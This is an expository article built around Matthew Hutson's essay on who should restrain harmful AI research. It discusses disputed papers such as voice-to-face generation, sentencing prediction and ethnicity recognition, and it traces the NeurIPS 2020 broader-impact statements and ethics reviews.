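# Matthew Hutson's New Yorker essay "Who Should Stop Unethical A.I.?"

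## The essay and the research disputes of 2018 and 2019

The New Yorker published the journalist Matthew Hutson's essay "Who Should Stop Unethical A.I.?" on 15 February 2021. The essay describes a disagreement among machine-learning researchers, who build systems that learn patterns from data, about whether their field should restrain research that could do harm, and who would do so. Most of what Hutson describes is self-governance, in which researchers, conferences and companies hold research back by their own norms and rules, without a law that compels them.

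The essay opens with two posters Hutson passed at conferences in 2019. It follows the online row over one of them, then turns to other papers that drew similar anger, proposed remedies, and the rules some conferences had adopted by 2020. Older cases from physics, medicine and biology come near the end. Hutson presents conferences, the researchers and companies who hold the results, and governments as possible answers to the title's question, but doesn't choose between them. He calls the current arrangement "a matter of norms, not rules", and ends with a student who stood beside a poster and admitted to not wanting the research to succeed.

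### Conferences, peer reviewers and ethics boards

Conferences, rather than journals, are the main outlet for peer-reviewed research in computer science. Researchers present accepted papers as talks or posters, and acceptance at a big conference is one of the main ways the field recognizes good work. One of the biggest, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), accepted just over 1,400 papers in 2019. Subbarao Kambhampati, a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Hutson that once top conferences accept dubious studies, researchers have much less credibility when they object to commercial products such as software that judges job candidates by their faces.

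Peer reviewers, other researchers in the same area, recommend which papers to accept. They check whether the method is sound and the result is new, and they watch for plagiarism and conflicts of interest. Traditionally, nobody asked them to consider what an invention might do to society.

Before biologists and psychologists start research on human subjects, a separate committee called an institutional review board (IRB) examines the proposal and can approve it, demand changes or refuse it. US rules require the board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are outside science and one with no other tie to the institution.

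Most AI research never reaches an IRB, in large part because of the definitions in the US federal rules. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the online text of those rules, defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher gathers information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher handles. A researcher who downloads publicly available video clips usually does neither. The rules also exempt research that reuses identifiable private information if that information is publicly available. They cover only research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so a company's privately funded project often falls outside them.

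Even if an IRB did receive an AI project, it would have to leave out the effects that most of the critics in Hutson's essay care about. When it weighs risks, it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Hutson attributes this rule to a fear that political debate would slow approvals. The board therefore considers what the study might do to its participants, but not what happens when others use the published result. The regulations offer little protection to anyone else. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, a document from the US Department of Health and Human Services, cites a duty to report unanticipated risks to "subjects or others" and a provision on fetuses and newborns, and finds that the rules do not otherwise explicitly address harm to non-subjects. Some scholars have proposed expanding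 the remit of IRBs to cover more AI work.

### Two systems that draw faces from voices

Hutson saw two posters describing similar systems from different teams. He saw the first, Speech2Face, in June 2019 at Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), another large AI conference, in Long Beach, California. He saw the second, for the paper that drew the protest, at NeurIPS in Vancouver that December.

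*Speech2Face* (Oh, Freeman and colleagues, 2019), by a group that included researchers at MIT, describes a system that draws a speaker's face from a recording of their voice. The system converts up to six seconds of speech into a spectrogram, a record of the sound's frequencies over time. A neural network called the voice encoder turns the spectrogram into a list of 4,096 numbers, and another network uses the numbers to draw a face, always front-on and with a neutral expression. The team trained the encoder on about 1.7 million pairs of speech and face from YouTube videos, teaching it to match the list that an existing face-recognition network computes from a picture of the same speaker. No human had to label the data, because each video already paired a voice with a face.

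To test the results, the team ran a commercial face-analysis program on the generated faces and the real ones. The program gave both the same male or female label 94 percent of the time. Age also matched well, as did ethnicity for people the program labeled white or Asian. Ethnicity matched less well for those it labeled black or Indian, which the team attributed to their smaller numbers in the data. Detailed facial proportions matched only weakly, with the highest correlation, 0.38, for those of the nose. The team also used a voice to search 5,000 photographs for its owner, and the right photograph came first 10.9 percent of the time. The team compared this with a chance rate of 1 percent, but a random pick from 5,000 photographs would be right 0.02 percent of the time, so it's unclear by how much the system beat guessing.

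Oh and colleagues put an ethics section near the front of their paper. They call the project "a purely academic investigation", say that it produces average-looking faces and not images of specific individuals, and warn that their videos don't represent the world's population equally. They also report that the system sometimes gave female features to high-pitched male voices, such as those of boys, and that it produced different faces for one Asian man when he spoke Chinese and English. The face for his English was a white man's, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Generates Humans' Faces Based on Their Voices*. The magazine also reported that Nick Sullivan, head of cryptography at the internet company Cloudflare, was surprised to find his photograph in the paper, since the researchers had never contacted him. Sullivan thought it would have been polite to ask, though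 the legal position on using public YouTube clips was fairly clear.

The NeurIPS system works differently. Wen, Singh and Raj, in *Face Reconstruction from Voice using Generative Adversarial Networks*, start with a network that they had already trained to tell speakers apart, and which boils a recording down to 64 numbers. A generator turns these into a color image 64 pixels wide and 64 high. During training two further networks grade the image. A discriminator estimates the probability $F_d$ that it is a real photograph, and a classifier estimates the probability $F_c$ that it shows the person who was speaking. For each generated face $\hat f$ and speaker $y$, training pushes the generator to increase

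$$\log F_d(\hat f) + \log F_c(\hat f)[y].$$

The first term rewards realism, and the second rewards resemblance to the right person. The data covered 1,225 people, with 189 held out for testing.

For new recordings of people in the training set, the generated face identified the right person out of 924 in 61.7 percent of cases. Results for people outside the training set were much weaker. A gender classifier agreed with the speaker's known gender on 96.45 percent of the generated faces. In a harder test, the researchers used the face generated from a voice to choose between two photographs, one of the speaker and one of somebody else. The choice was right 76.07 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When both photographs showed people of the same gender, this fell to 59.69 percent. Well over half of the system's advantage over chance therefore came from getting gender right.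 This fits Hutson's impression at the posters that the faces matched, at best, what a casual listener might guess.

One reviewer had the same suspicion about *Face Reconstruction from Voice using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019). On the paper's NeurIPS review page, the reviewer complains that the faces probably match attributes such as gender and race "but not much about identities", and that the same-gender result is only slightly above chance. The same reviewer wanted baselines. Another called the work thought-provoking and suggested a test with human judges. Neither mentions ethics, and the paper has no ethics section, but the reviewers did a fairly good job of what the conference had asked them to do. According to the NeurIPS decision note, the rebuttal moved one reviewer from weak rejection to acceptance, and the paper was accepted.

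### Hanna's objections and Singh's replies

Alex Hanna, a trans woman and sociologist who studied AI ethics at Google, called the NeurIPS paper transphobic on Twitter and argued that this line of research "shouldn't exist". In the confused debate that followed, some people thought the software could help identify criminals, while others insisted that a voice reveals nothing about its owner's appearance. Hutson calls that second claim incorrect, and both teams' test results contradict it. Several people said they weren't sure exactly what was wrong with the work. Hanna later gave Hutson four objections by phone.

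Her first objection concerns a fact, or at least a definition. The paper's opening sentence lists gender among "a person's biophysical parameters". Hanna said that gender is an identity, and that the way a voice resonates in the skull does not depend on being male or female. The paper is also inconsistent, since a paragraph later Wen and colleagues list gender with age and ethnicity as a demographic factor. But correcting the wording would not change the system, so this objection is a reason to revise the paper and not obviously a reason to stop the research.

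Hanna also expected the system to work better on the voices of cis people (those whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth) than on those of trans people. This too is a factual claim that an experiment could settle. Wen and colleagues report only overall gender accuracy, so their paper doesn't show whose voices produced the 3.55 percent of faces with the wrong gender. Neither they nor the Speech2Face team tested Hanna's prediction, but the Speech2Face paper makes it plausible, because its examples of boys given female faces show that a similar system relied on pitch.

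The third objection is that if the software does fail more often for trans people, it may harm them by misrepresenting them. The fourth concerns its possible use for surveillance. Hanna combined the two in an example. If a trans person ends up on a most-wanted list and the police circulate a generated portrait, "you have your old face following you around the Internet", which she called a representational harm. The preprint by the same three authors, *Reconstructing faces from voices* (2019), had already raised forensic use, describing its method as "more appropriate in a voice-forensic setting" than an earlier one that needed clean, standardized recordings. The published version omits that line. The system's weak results on strangers make it a poor tool for finding anyone, but they also make a wrong portrait more likely if somebody uses it anyway.

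Rita Singh, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the paper's senior authors, replied to Hutson by e-mail. She defended sorting faces into two categories by saying that thousands of papers in hundreds of fields divide their results by gender. This appeal to common practice doesn't answer the point that gender is not a biophysical quantity. Hutson then showed her a tweet in which an Austrian computer scientist asked readers to picture the face they would least want to have, and then to imagine the software producing it. "I can see why this is disturbing," Singh wrote. As reassurance, she said that the pictures show people as male or female and not as transgender, and that their resolution is low. The low resolution is relevant to concerns about surveillance. Her other point nearly restates Hanna's objection, because a system that must draw every speaker as a man or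 a woman can draw a trans person wrongly. Hutson thought Singh and Hanna were unlikely to agree.

The research continued after the protest. By June 2020, *Speech Fusion to Face*, a paper by another team, had proposed ways to improve the quality of such images.

### Four other disputed papers

In November 2019, people on Twitter criticized a paper at Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, a leading conference on language software. *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that reads the prosecutor's accusation and predicts the prison term for each charge. The researchers collected 238,749 criminal cases from the published records of China's Supreme People's Court. The system predicted the exact term 8.92 percent of the time and came within 20 percent of it in 42.61 percent of cases.

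The August 2019 version of the paper already had a section on ethics. In it, Chen and colleagues warn that a model may learn past discrimination and that judges may come to depend on it too much, and they recommend using it only as an anonymous check on a sentence that a judge has already passed. A rule requiring an ethics discussion would therefore not have prevented this dispute, because the critics objected to the task itself. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020), on who should decide what uses of language technology are appropriate, cites Chen and colleagues' paper.

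Critics had more to object to in *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2018), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. They built a set of face images of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean people in China and a model to tell the groups apart. In June 2019 a Reddit user linked to the paper and called it dystopian, given China's detention of Uyghurs in camps. The news site Coda Story covered the "viral study" that year. It also reported that DeepGlint, a Chinese company that advertised Uyghur recognition to police, was sponsoring a face-recognition contest at Imperial College London. The organizers had removed the sponsor by 9 August 2019.

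Getting the article itself withdrawn proved harder. Its publisher, Wiley, issued a formal expression of concern in September 2020, more than a year after the Reddit post. Needham, writing for Reuters, later reported that Curtin University in Australia, where one of the authors had worked, found a breach of its ethics code and asked Wiley to retract the study. The authors had recruited hundreds of students as subjects, and the university said that its academic should have sought ethics approval. Wiley's notice was still in place in March 2024, when the journal published a *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024). The concerns in it are about when the authors collected the images and a figure they reused without permission. Public anger at the technology's purpose may well have prompted the scrutiny, but the university and the publisher acted on consent, dates and permissions, because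 those were what their rules covered.

The third case took place in person, at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New Orleans in early 2018. A speaker described software that uses police records to estimate whether a gang was behind a crime. Audience members asked whether it might mislabel suspects as gang members. The speaker, exasperated, answered that he was just "a researcher", and one listener walked out reciting a song about the Nazi rocket scientist Wernher von Braun. The question was good, and more to the point than much of what appeared on Twitter about the voice-to-face paper. But it came after the work was finished, and nobody in the room had a duty to follow it up.

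Critics can also misunderstand the research they object to. "Predicting the Politics of an Image Using Webly Supervised Data", a NeurIPS paper from 2019, drew comments such as "Our field is broken y'all". At least two prominent researchers had assumed from the poster that the system guessed people's politics from their faces. It actually predicts a news outlet's political leaning from the photographs it publishes. Both researchers withdrew their criticism once they understood this, and one publicly apologized for not checking the paper. More troublingly, the system can also alter a photograph to suit one political camp, for instance by replacing a politician's smile with a scowl, so a tool for spotting slanted images could also help people make them. Hutson found only one comment that raised this concern. False alarms are embarrassing but easy to retract, and the more serious problem is that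 they may distract critics from a real danger.

Katie Shilton, an information scientist at the University of Maryland, dealt with such worries in a calmer setting. She chaired a research-ethics committee that advises conferences on human-computer interaction when their organizers ask, and whose decisions are nonbinding. She told Hutson that questions about a technology's possible impact tend to fall into four categories:

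- AI that someone could easily turn against a population, such as facial recognition, location tracking and other surveillance
- technologies that sort people by traits such as gender or sexual orientation, and so may "harden people into categories that don't fit well"
- research on automated weapons
- tools for creating alternate realities through fake news, voices or images

Shilton herself put Speech2Face in the second category. The ethnicity paper belongs in the first, and the gang-crime model probably does too. The photo-altering half of the image-politics paper falls under the fourth. Prison-term prediction doesn't fit well in any of them, because the worry is that a court will rely on a program's estimate when it sets a sentence.

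## The arguments for and against self-governance, 2018 to 2020

Before most of these disputes, twelve computer scientists had proposed a way to deal with them during peer review. Their proposal, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), first appeared in March 2018 as a blog post for the Association for Computing Machinery. They complained that computing researchers describe only the benefits of their inventions, and compared this to doctors writing up a treatment without mentioning its side effects.

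They proposed that reviewers insist that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors already promote the benefits of their work in most papers, so in practice they would have to add the harms, and support them with earlier research or reputable press reports. Reviewers would start out lenient about what counts as reasonable. One suggested test was whether the media had covered a harm significantly. For example, a proposal for robots that care for old people at home would have to discuss the more than one million Americans who work in home health care. If it didn't, reviewers would reject it for misrepresenting its impact.

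If the harms seemed to outweigh the benefits, reviewers would first encourage the authors to describe other technologies or policies that could reduce them. (In Hutson's essay, reviewers would require this, which is a bit stronger than the post.) If a project still looked harmful on balance, Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to be very critical of it as a grant proposal, because taxpayers shouldn't fund research that hurts them. But they thought conferences should still publish such a paper. Employers would later penalize someone who kept choosing antisocial projects, as they would a plagiarist, when deciding on jobs, tenure and promotion.

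Under the proposal, a reviewer could reject a paper for hiding a harm, but not for the harm itself. That was milder than it sounded in *The ethics of computer science* (Gibney, 2018), which presented the choice as disclosing harms or risking rejection and included Hecht's warning that the field could become like the oil and tobacco industries. The post doesn't say who would decide that a researcher's choice of projects had become antisocial.

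Hecht and colleagues chose peer review because researchers already ran it and used it to decide which papers to publish. In many communities, reviewers could ask for a discussion of harms in the next paper they read, without waiting for a new rule. Hecht and colleagues also expected this to change what people worked on, since authors who had to write about harms would have a reason to design their work to avoid them. Peer review doesn't cover commercial products or papers that researchers post online without review, so they asked technology journalists to raise the same questions about those.

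They expected authors to object that nobody can predict how others will use an invention. They answered that authors already make such predictions when they promise benefits, and that some harms, such as job losses from self-driving cars, had been obvious for years. This is a good answer to anyone who claims social benefits, but a weaker one to someone whose theoretical paper claims none. They also expected some authors to paste in stock paragraphs, and thought even those would be better than silence.

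### Whether reviewers can judge consequences

Katie Shilton told Hutson that relying on reviewers has advantages and drawbacks. They know the technology and are close to the research, but many computer scientists have no training in research ethics, and it takes some training even to notice that a paper raises an ethical question. She also thought it much harder to judge a technology's possible consequences than to judge how someone did the research.

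In 2019 her committee received ten inquiries, mostly about methods, such as how much to pay crowd-workers or whether researchers may use data that hackers stole from a website. By 2020 more people were asking the harder question of whether a line of research should exist at all.

The voice-to-face reviews never mentioned ethics, which supports Shilton's worry, though nobody had asked the reviewers to consider ethics. Authors may do no better than reviewers. According to *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations*, many computer scientists see the value of anticipating harm but tend to deal with it only in hindsight.

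The best reply to Shilton is that Hecht and colleagues mostly asked reviewers to check whether a paper discussed its possible harms, which is easier than judging those harms. A reviewer can notice that a paper on fake video never mentions fraud without knowing how much fraud the work will cause. Shilton herself pointed out that computer-security conferences had a history of asking for ethics statements. Two of the main ones require authors to explain what they have done, or plan to do, about any vulnerabilities they expose. But a security flaw is usually specific, and its discoverer can often warn the company that can fix it, whereas a researcher who builds a system that sorts people by ethnicity has nobody comparable to warn.

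### Publishing a danger as a warning

Ethicists call a technology dual-use if people can use it for both good and harmful ends. Nearly everything is dual-use to some degree, so researchers can't decide whether to publish based on the label alone. One common defense of publishing alarming work is that people can't prepare for a danger they don't know about.

Michal Kosinski, a professor of organizational behavior at Stanford, used this defense for a study of faces and sexual orientation. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Kosinski and Wang trained and tested a classifier on 35,326 photographs from a US dating website. Given one photograph each of a gay person and a straight person of the same sex, it correctly identified which was gay 81 percent of the time for men and 71 percent for women. With five photographs of each person, it was correct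 91 and 83 percent of the time. Kosinski told Hutson, "I think the genie is out of the bottle", and said that the aim was to sound a warning, because a repressive government could already be using similar methods.

The accuracy figures are easy to misread because they describe choosing between one gay man and one straight man, which is a different task from scanning a crowd. If 6 percent of men are gay and each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, a cut-off with the same error rate for both groups would classify about 73 percent of men correctly. About 85 percent of the men it picked out would be straight, though a government willing to punish the wrong people could still use it.

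The main scientific rebuttal is about what the classifier detects. Kosinski and Wang thought that much of the difference lay in the shape of the face, and suggested hormones before birth as a cause. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions and found differences in makeup, glasses, facial hair and outdoor work. For pairs of women, a rule that used only eyeshadow was right 63 percent of the time. Adding six questions about appearance and lifestyle raised this to 70 percent, almost as good as the classifier with one photograph. They give no such comparison for men, on whom the classifier did better.

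They also argue that camera angle can make faces appear to differ in bone structure. A selfie taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they suspect that straight men take more selfies from that angle. Kosinski and Wang had responded to the grooming explanation by noting that their classifier also worked on gay men's Facebook pictures, but people choose those pictures too. In an earlier experiment, human judges identified gay men with about 58 percent accuracy from Facebook pictures the men had chosen themselves, and with 52 percent accuracy from pictures their friends had posted.

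Kosinski and Wang later wrote in an author note that two other teams had replicated the study with their own data. This is evidence that the accuracy is real, but the result would also replicate if the classifier used only grooming and camera angle. The rebuttal weakens the biological explanation more than the warning, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that the privacy concern remains. The rebuttal does make the danger seem easier to avoid, since people can change their glasses or photographs more easily than the shape of their jaws.

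Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, partly accepted the argument that such papers serve as warnings, but he didn't want a steady run of intrusive papers from researchers who all said they were just pointing things out. Shilton suggested that a researcher who wanted to warn people could work with the media instead, "without providing so much how-to". This seems right for Kosinski's stated purpose, because persuading people that the method works takes some evidence but doesn't require helping anyone build it.

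The same argument came up over another paper at the 2019 language conference where the prison-term paper drew criticism. "Read, Attend and Comment", by two researchers at Microsoft and two at a Chinese state lab, describes software that writes comments on news articles. One critic said its main uses seemed to be trolling and disinformation. Another researcher called publication "the ethical choice", saying that openness gets people to discuss the problem. Eric Horvitz, who then directed Microsoft's research labs, read the exchange and helped add a passage on political manipulation to the final version. The authors didn't release the software's code.

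OpenAI had withheld a system more deliberately that February. It announced GPT-2, which writes plausible text, but held back the larger versions for fear that people would mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this a staged release, meaning it would publish the system in steps while people studied the risks. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe the reaction in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a fake-news generator, and eventually released it in full so others could study defenses.

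Both groups borrowed from computer security, where researchers usually disclose a flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask when that reasoning applies to A.I. research. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge but couldn't have found it themselves. It helps defenders if a good defense exists, the paper makes it easier to find, and people can adopt it with little effort. Disclosing software flaws helps defenders because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically.

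Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which are harder to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a gang that faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. The gang exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which nobody wants to abolish. Software that detects fake voices might help, but somebody would have to run it on private calls and tolerate false alarms. Attackers can also use a public detector to discard the fakes it catches. When the Grover team removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, at least until the team retrained it.

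Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion is more cautious than Hutson's summary of it, in which disclosure helps defenders in software security and "the reverse is true" in AI. They argue tentatively that publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases", and that this will happen more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publication.

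They also answer Kosinski's point about the genie, saying that a powerful state may well have the method already, but many less capable abusers don't. They want researchers to ignore the thought that some other team will publish anyway and ask instead what they would want the whole field to do, because if everyone reasons that someone else will publish, someone will.

### Bias in a paper and bias in a product

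In June 2020 the argument turned to whether researchers should worry about a flawed system before anyone sells it. PULSE, from a team at Duke University, turns a pixelated face into a sharp one. It can't recover the original, because many different faces shrink to the same few pixels. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, instead took StyleGAN, a face generator from the chip company NVIDIA, and searched its possible inputs $z$ for one that satisfies

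$$\|DS(G(z)) - I_{LR}\|_p^p \le \epsilon.$$

Here $G(z)$ is the generated face, $DS$ shrinks it, $I_{LR}$ is the pixelated picture and $\epsilon$ is the allowed mismatch. A Twitter user gave the program a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased. He added that the consequences are "considerably more dire in a deployed product than in an academic paper". Both statements drew objections. Andrey Kurenkov writes in The Gradient that Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, objected to the idea that bias comes only from data. LeCun answered that he was talking about this particular case, and that data was the main source of bias in most modern systems.

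He was probably close to right about this particular case. Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper and tested several explanations. The program found a matching face for 79.2 percent of Black people and 83.4 percent of white people, a gap they thought too small to be the main cause of the bias. Starting the search from many random points didn't help. They came to suspect StyleGAN, and cited an analysis in which 72.6 percent of its faces were white. But the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from StyleGAN with a different search, so the team's method may have contributed.

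LeCun's comparison between papers and products matters more for self-governance. In The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020), Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, replied that LeCun's own lab regularly turned research into products, and that research sets norms for the engineers who build those products. LeCun said he had never suggested otherwise. Others on Twitter pointed out that when researchers publish a trained model, people use it.

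If the PULSE team's diagnosis is right, PULSE itself inherited its bias from a model that other researchers had published. *A discussion of discussions on AI bias* describes the same kind of failure in a commercial image tool. An Asian graduate student at MIT asked the tool for a professional profile picture and got back a white face with blue eyes. LeCun was surely right that such a failure does more harm in a product, but it doesn't follow that researchers can leave the checking to whoever builds the product.

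A 2025 paper in Nature by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined how much computer-vision research feeds into surveillance. According to the press release, which Scimex published as *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they studied more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from CVPR, the conference where Hutson saw Speech2Face, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people. The number of papers that fed into surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

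404 Media's *How the "Surveillance AI Pipeline" Literally Objectifies Human Beings* explains the study's method, based on an earlier version. The team read 100 papers and 100 patents, then searched the rest automatically for a list of surveillance words. Of the documents it read, 68 percent specifically enabled extracting data about bodies or body parts, and 1 percent targeted only non-humans. Many authors used the word "object" for a person.

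These numbers have limits. The category of data about people includes a car's camera detecting a pedestrian. A patent may never become a product, and an inventor may cite a paper without relying on it. The fivefold rise is in the raw count, and the conference also grew a lot over those decades. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that computer-vision research is separate from its uses. It supports Raji's general point about research, though it didn't measure whether biased papers lead to biased products.

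### Refusing to do the work

A researcher who distrusts self-governance can stop doing the research. In early 2020, during the argument over the new NeurIPS impact statements, Joe Redmon gave up computer-vision research because of its military and surveillance uses. As a graduate student, Redmon had built YOLO, a fast system for finding objects in images, and three papers on it had been cited more than 25,000 times by the time of Hutson's essay. The 2018 paper on YOLO's third version had already included a dark joke about the technology being "in good hands" at Google and Facebook.

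Redmon's exit removed a talented person from the field, but anyone could still use the papers. It may have had more effect as an example to others. Trinity College Dublin quotes Birhane, who works there, urging computer-vision researchers to use their right to conscientious objection and to protest together.

Hecht expected a less dramatic effect to be more common. He told Hutson that if authors have to be open about harms, some will decide they don't want to debate them publicly and will pick another topic. This is plausible, because it only requires researchers to dislike embarrassment. But others could still take up the abandoned topics, and the student in Hecht's own anecdote carried out and presented the research despite not wanting it to succeed.

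Employers and funders push researchers in the opposite direction. At the 2019 NeurIPS conference, a graduate student told the organizers about feeling "a bit heartbroken" to see a National Security Agency recruiting booth, and the treasurer replied that they had no policy for excluding sponsors. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) checked 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found documented military or surveillance ties for 44 percent, and about 30 percent of those didn't disclose them publicly. A tie can be one activity of a large conglomerate, so the 44 percent doesn't measure how much of the sponsors' money comes from weapons or spying. But it suggests that many of the field's employers want the work that Redmon refused to do. Garcia and Katirai say that awareness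 alone isn't enough.

### Ethics boards and regulators

Some of the people Hutson interviewed considered oversight from outside the field. Ben Zevenbergen, a research scientist at Google, thought that IRBs might be able to act despite the rule against weighing long-range effects, because the consequences of a new AI system may appear too soon to count as long-range. Other scholars would expand the definition of a human subject to include people whose photographs are used to train a face-recognition system, so that researchers might have to consult them or get their consent.

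Zevenbergen saw why researchers would resist this. Once they acknowledge that a data set has millions of human subjects, getting informed consent becomes a huge task, so they have an incentive to pretend it has none. Hutson suggests that consulting the people in the voice-to-face data might have brought out the objections earlier. Perhaps it would have, but one person's consent to the use of a photograph doesn't protect others from the finished system, such as people in a police database, who may be quite different from those in the training data.

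Kearns looked to government, at least for systems that companies already use. He called regulatory agencies "the natural point of enforcement" but said they no longer understood the technologies they regulated and had no way to audit them. In a report for the Brookings Institution, he and Aaron Roth proposed letting regulators run experiments on companies' algorithms. For example, an agency could test an advertising system for systematic bias without relying on the company's account.

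This would give outsiders access to the system people actually use, which peer reviewers lack, and it would have legal force. But it starts after a company has deployed the system, so it wouldn't have stopped any of the papers in Hutson's essay. It also depends on a government that wants to find the harm, and governments themselves buy surveillance technology and weapons. Garcia and Katirai point out that even the European Union's later AI law exempts military uses.

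### Precedents from other sciences

Kearns told Hutson that AI was in "a little bit of a Manhattan Project moment", and the essay's best precedent for self-governance comes from nuclear physics. In 1941 researchers withdrew papers on plutonium that they had submitted to Physical Review, and held them until the end of the Second World War. They acted before any harm was done and gave up credit to do so, but the war gave them urgency and an obvious enemy to keep the results from. Machine learning has tens of thousands of researchers in rival companies and countries, and many of its results have harmless uses that people want now.

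The American Society for Microbiology has a code of ethics that forbids research on bioweapons. This is also self-governance in advance, and it sets a clear limit that nearly everyone accepts. No such limit exists for most of the disputed AI papers. International law bans bioweapons too, so it's hard to know how much the code achieves by itself.

In the other cases, the response came after something had gone wrong. Two psychologists helped the CIA develop torture techniques between 2002 and 2009, and their colleagues censured them later. Professional disapproval may deter others, but it didn't prevent their involvement. The National Research Act of 1974, which led to today's IRBs, followed public outrage over abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Scientists still do much of the checking, but it took a law to make the checks routine, so this case is mostly evidence against leaving researchers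 to restrain themselves.

In 2014, after several laboratory safety lapses, the US government paused its funding for some experiments that could make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It later resumed the funding. The government could control this research quickly through funding because the researchers depended on public grants. A similar pause wouldn't affect a company that pays for its own AI research.

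## The first NeurIPS impact statements and ethics reviews, 2020

In early 2020 NeurIPS became one of the first large AI conferences to require authors to write about the harm their work might do, much as Hecht and colleagues had proposed. It also gave itself the power to reject papers on ethical grounds. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, led the ethics reviews. He told Hutson that no single paper had prompted them, but that another paper as contentious as those of 2019 would very likely have been accepted without some process in place.

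### The statement and the flag

The new rules had two separate parts, one of which applied to everybody. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required each paper to include a broader-impact statement on the work's ethical aspects and its possible good and bad consequences for society. The statement didn't count toward the eight-page limit. In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) said people doing very theoretical work could write that the discussion wasn't applicable, and it gave everyone else some unfinished sentences to complete. Reviewers then marked on their form whether the authors had addressed the impact adequately (yes, no or only partially).

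The organizers seem to have changed their minds about whether reviewers should see the statements. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said at first that they would appear only in the final versions of papers, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020). But according to the FAQ, the version for review should include them. About 9 percent of submissions had no statement, and the program chairs rejected none of them for that, although every accepted paper needed one in its final version.

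The ethics flag affected very few papers. Reviewers answered a separate question on the form about whether the submission raised ethical concerns. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) gave examples such as methods, applications or data that reinforce unfair bias or whose main purpose is to injure. A reviewer who answered yes added a short explanation, but was supposed to score the paper as if the concern didn't exist. If the area chair shared the concern and the technical reviews were strong, the paper went to ethics reviewers from a pool of 22 people who worked on subjects such as AI policy and fairness. According to Hutson, a panel of three read each paper. Littman had said that such a paper would need their approval to be accepted. Before rejecting one, though, the program chairs also involved the original reviewers, the area chair and a senior area chair.

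NeurIPS promised in the FAQ that it wouldn't reject a submission solely because of its broader-impact section, but warned in the call for papers that it might reject one on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". These policies were compatible because the ethical grounds concerned the research itself, not the statement about it. A paper presenting a harmful algorithm could therefore be rejected even if its statement was excellent. Hecht and colleagues had proposed nearly the reverse, with disclosure as the test.

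In *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020), Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who doesn't publish at NeurIPS, pointed out that a reviewer might overlook a danger until a candid impact statement mentioned it, and then flag the paper. NeurIPS could reject the paper and still truthfully deny that the statement was the sole reason. Hullman thought that an author who knew of a danger reviewers might miss would be slightly safer leaving it out. This incentive was probably weak for most authors, since ethics review reached so few papers, but it was strongest for those with the most to disclose.

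### The thirteen reviewed papers

Thirteen papers went to the ethics reviewers. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that NeurIPS rejected four and conditionally accepted seven. The program chairs didn't explain what happened to the other two. They told some of the seven teams to rewrite their broader-impact sections thoroughly and others to make changes such as removing a problematic data set. An area chair would check the final version before the acceptance took effect. A poor statement could therefore delay a paper's acceptance, but only if someone had flagged the paper.

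Hutson writes that reviewers flagged "a few dozen" of about ten thousand submissions. Only thirteen went to ethics reviewers because the chairs sent on only the flagged papers with strong technical reviews. This saved the work of judging the ethics of papers that would be rejected anyway, but it means the four rejections aren't a count of the unethical papers that NeurIPS turned away. Some of the flagged papers that never reached an ethics reviewer may have been worse. The number of flags is also a poor guide to how many papers deserved one, because reviewers had to notice a problem first, and Shilton doubted that many computer scientists had the training to do so.

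Still, four rejections among more than 9,000 submissions is fewer than one in 2,000. Prunkl and colleagues point out that NeurIPS considered the effects on society that IRBs leave out, but only after the researchers had finished. By then a team can still remove a data set or rewrite a paragraph, but it has already developed its method. NeurIPS also let authors post their papers online before review, so rejection denied them a prestigious publication without necessarily taking the paper out of circulation.

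### How good the statements were

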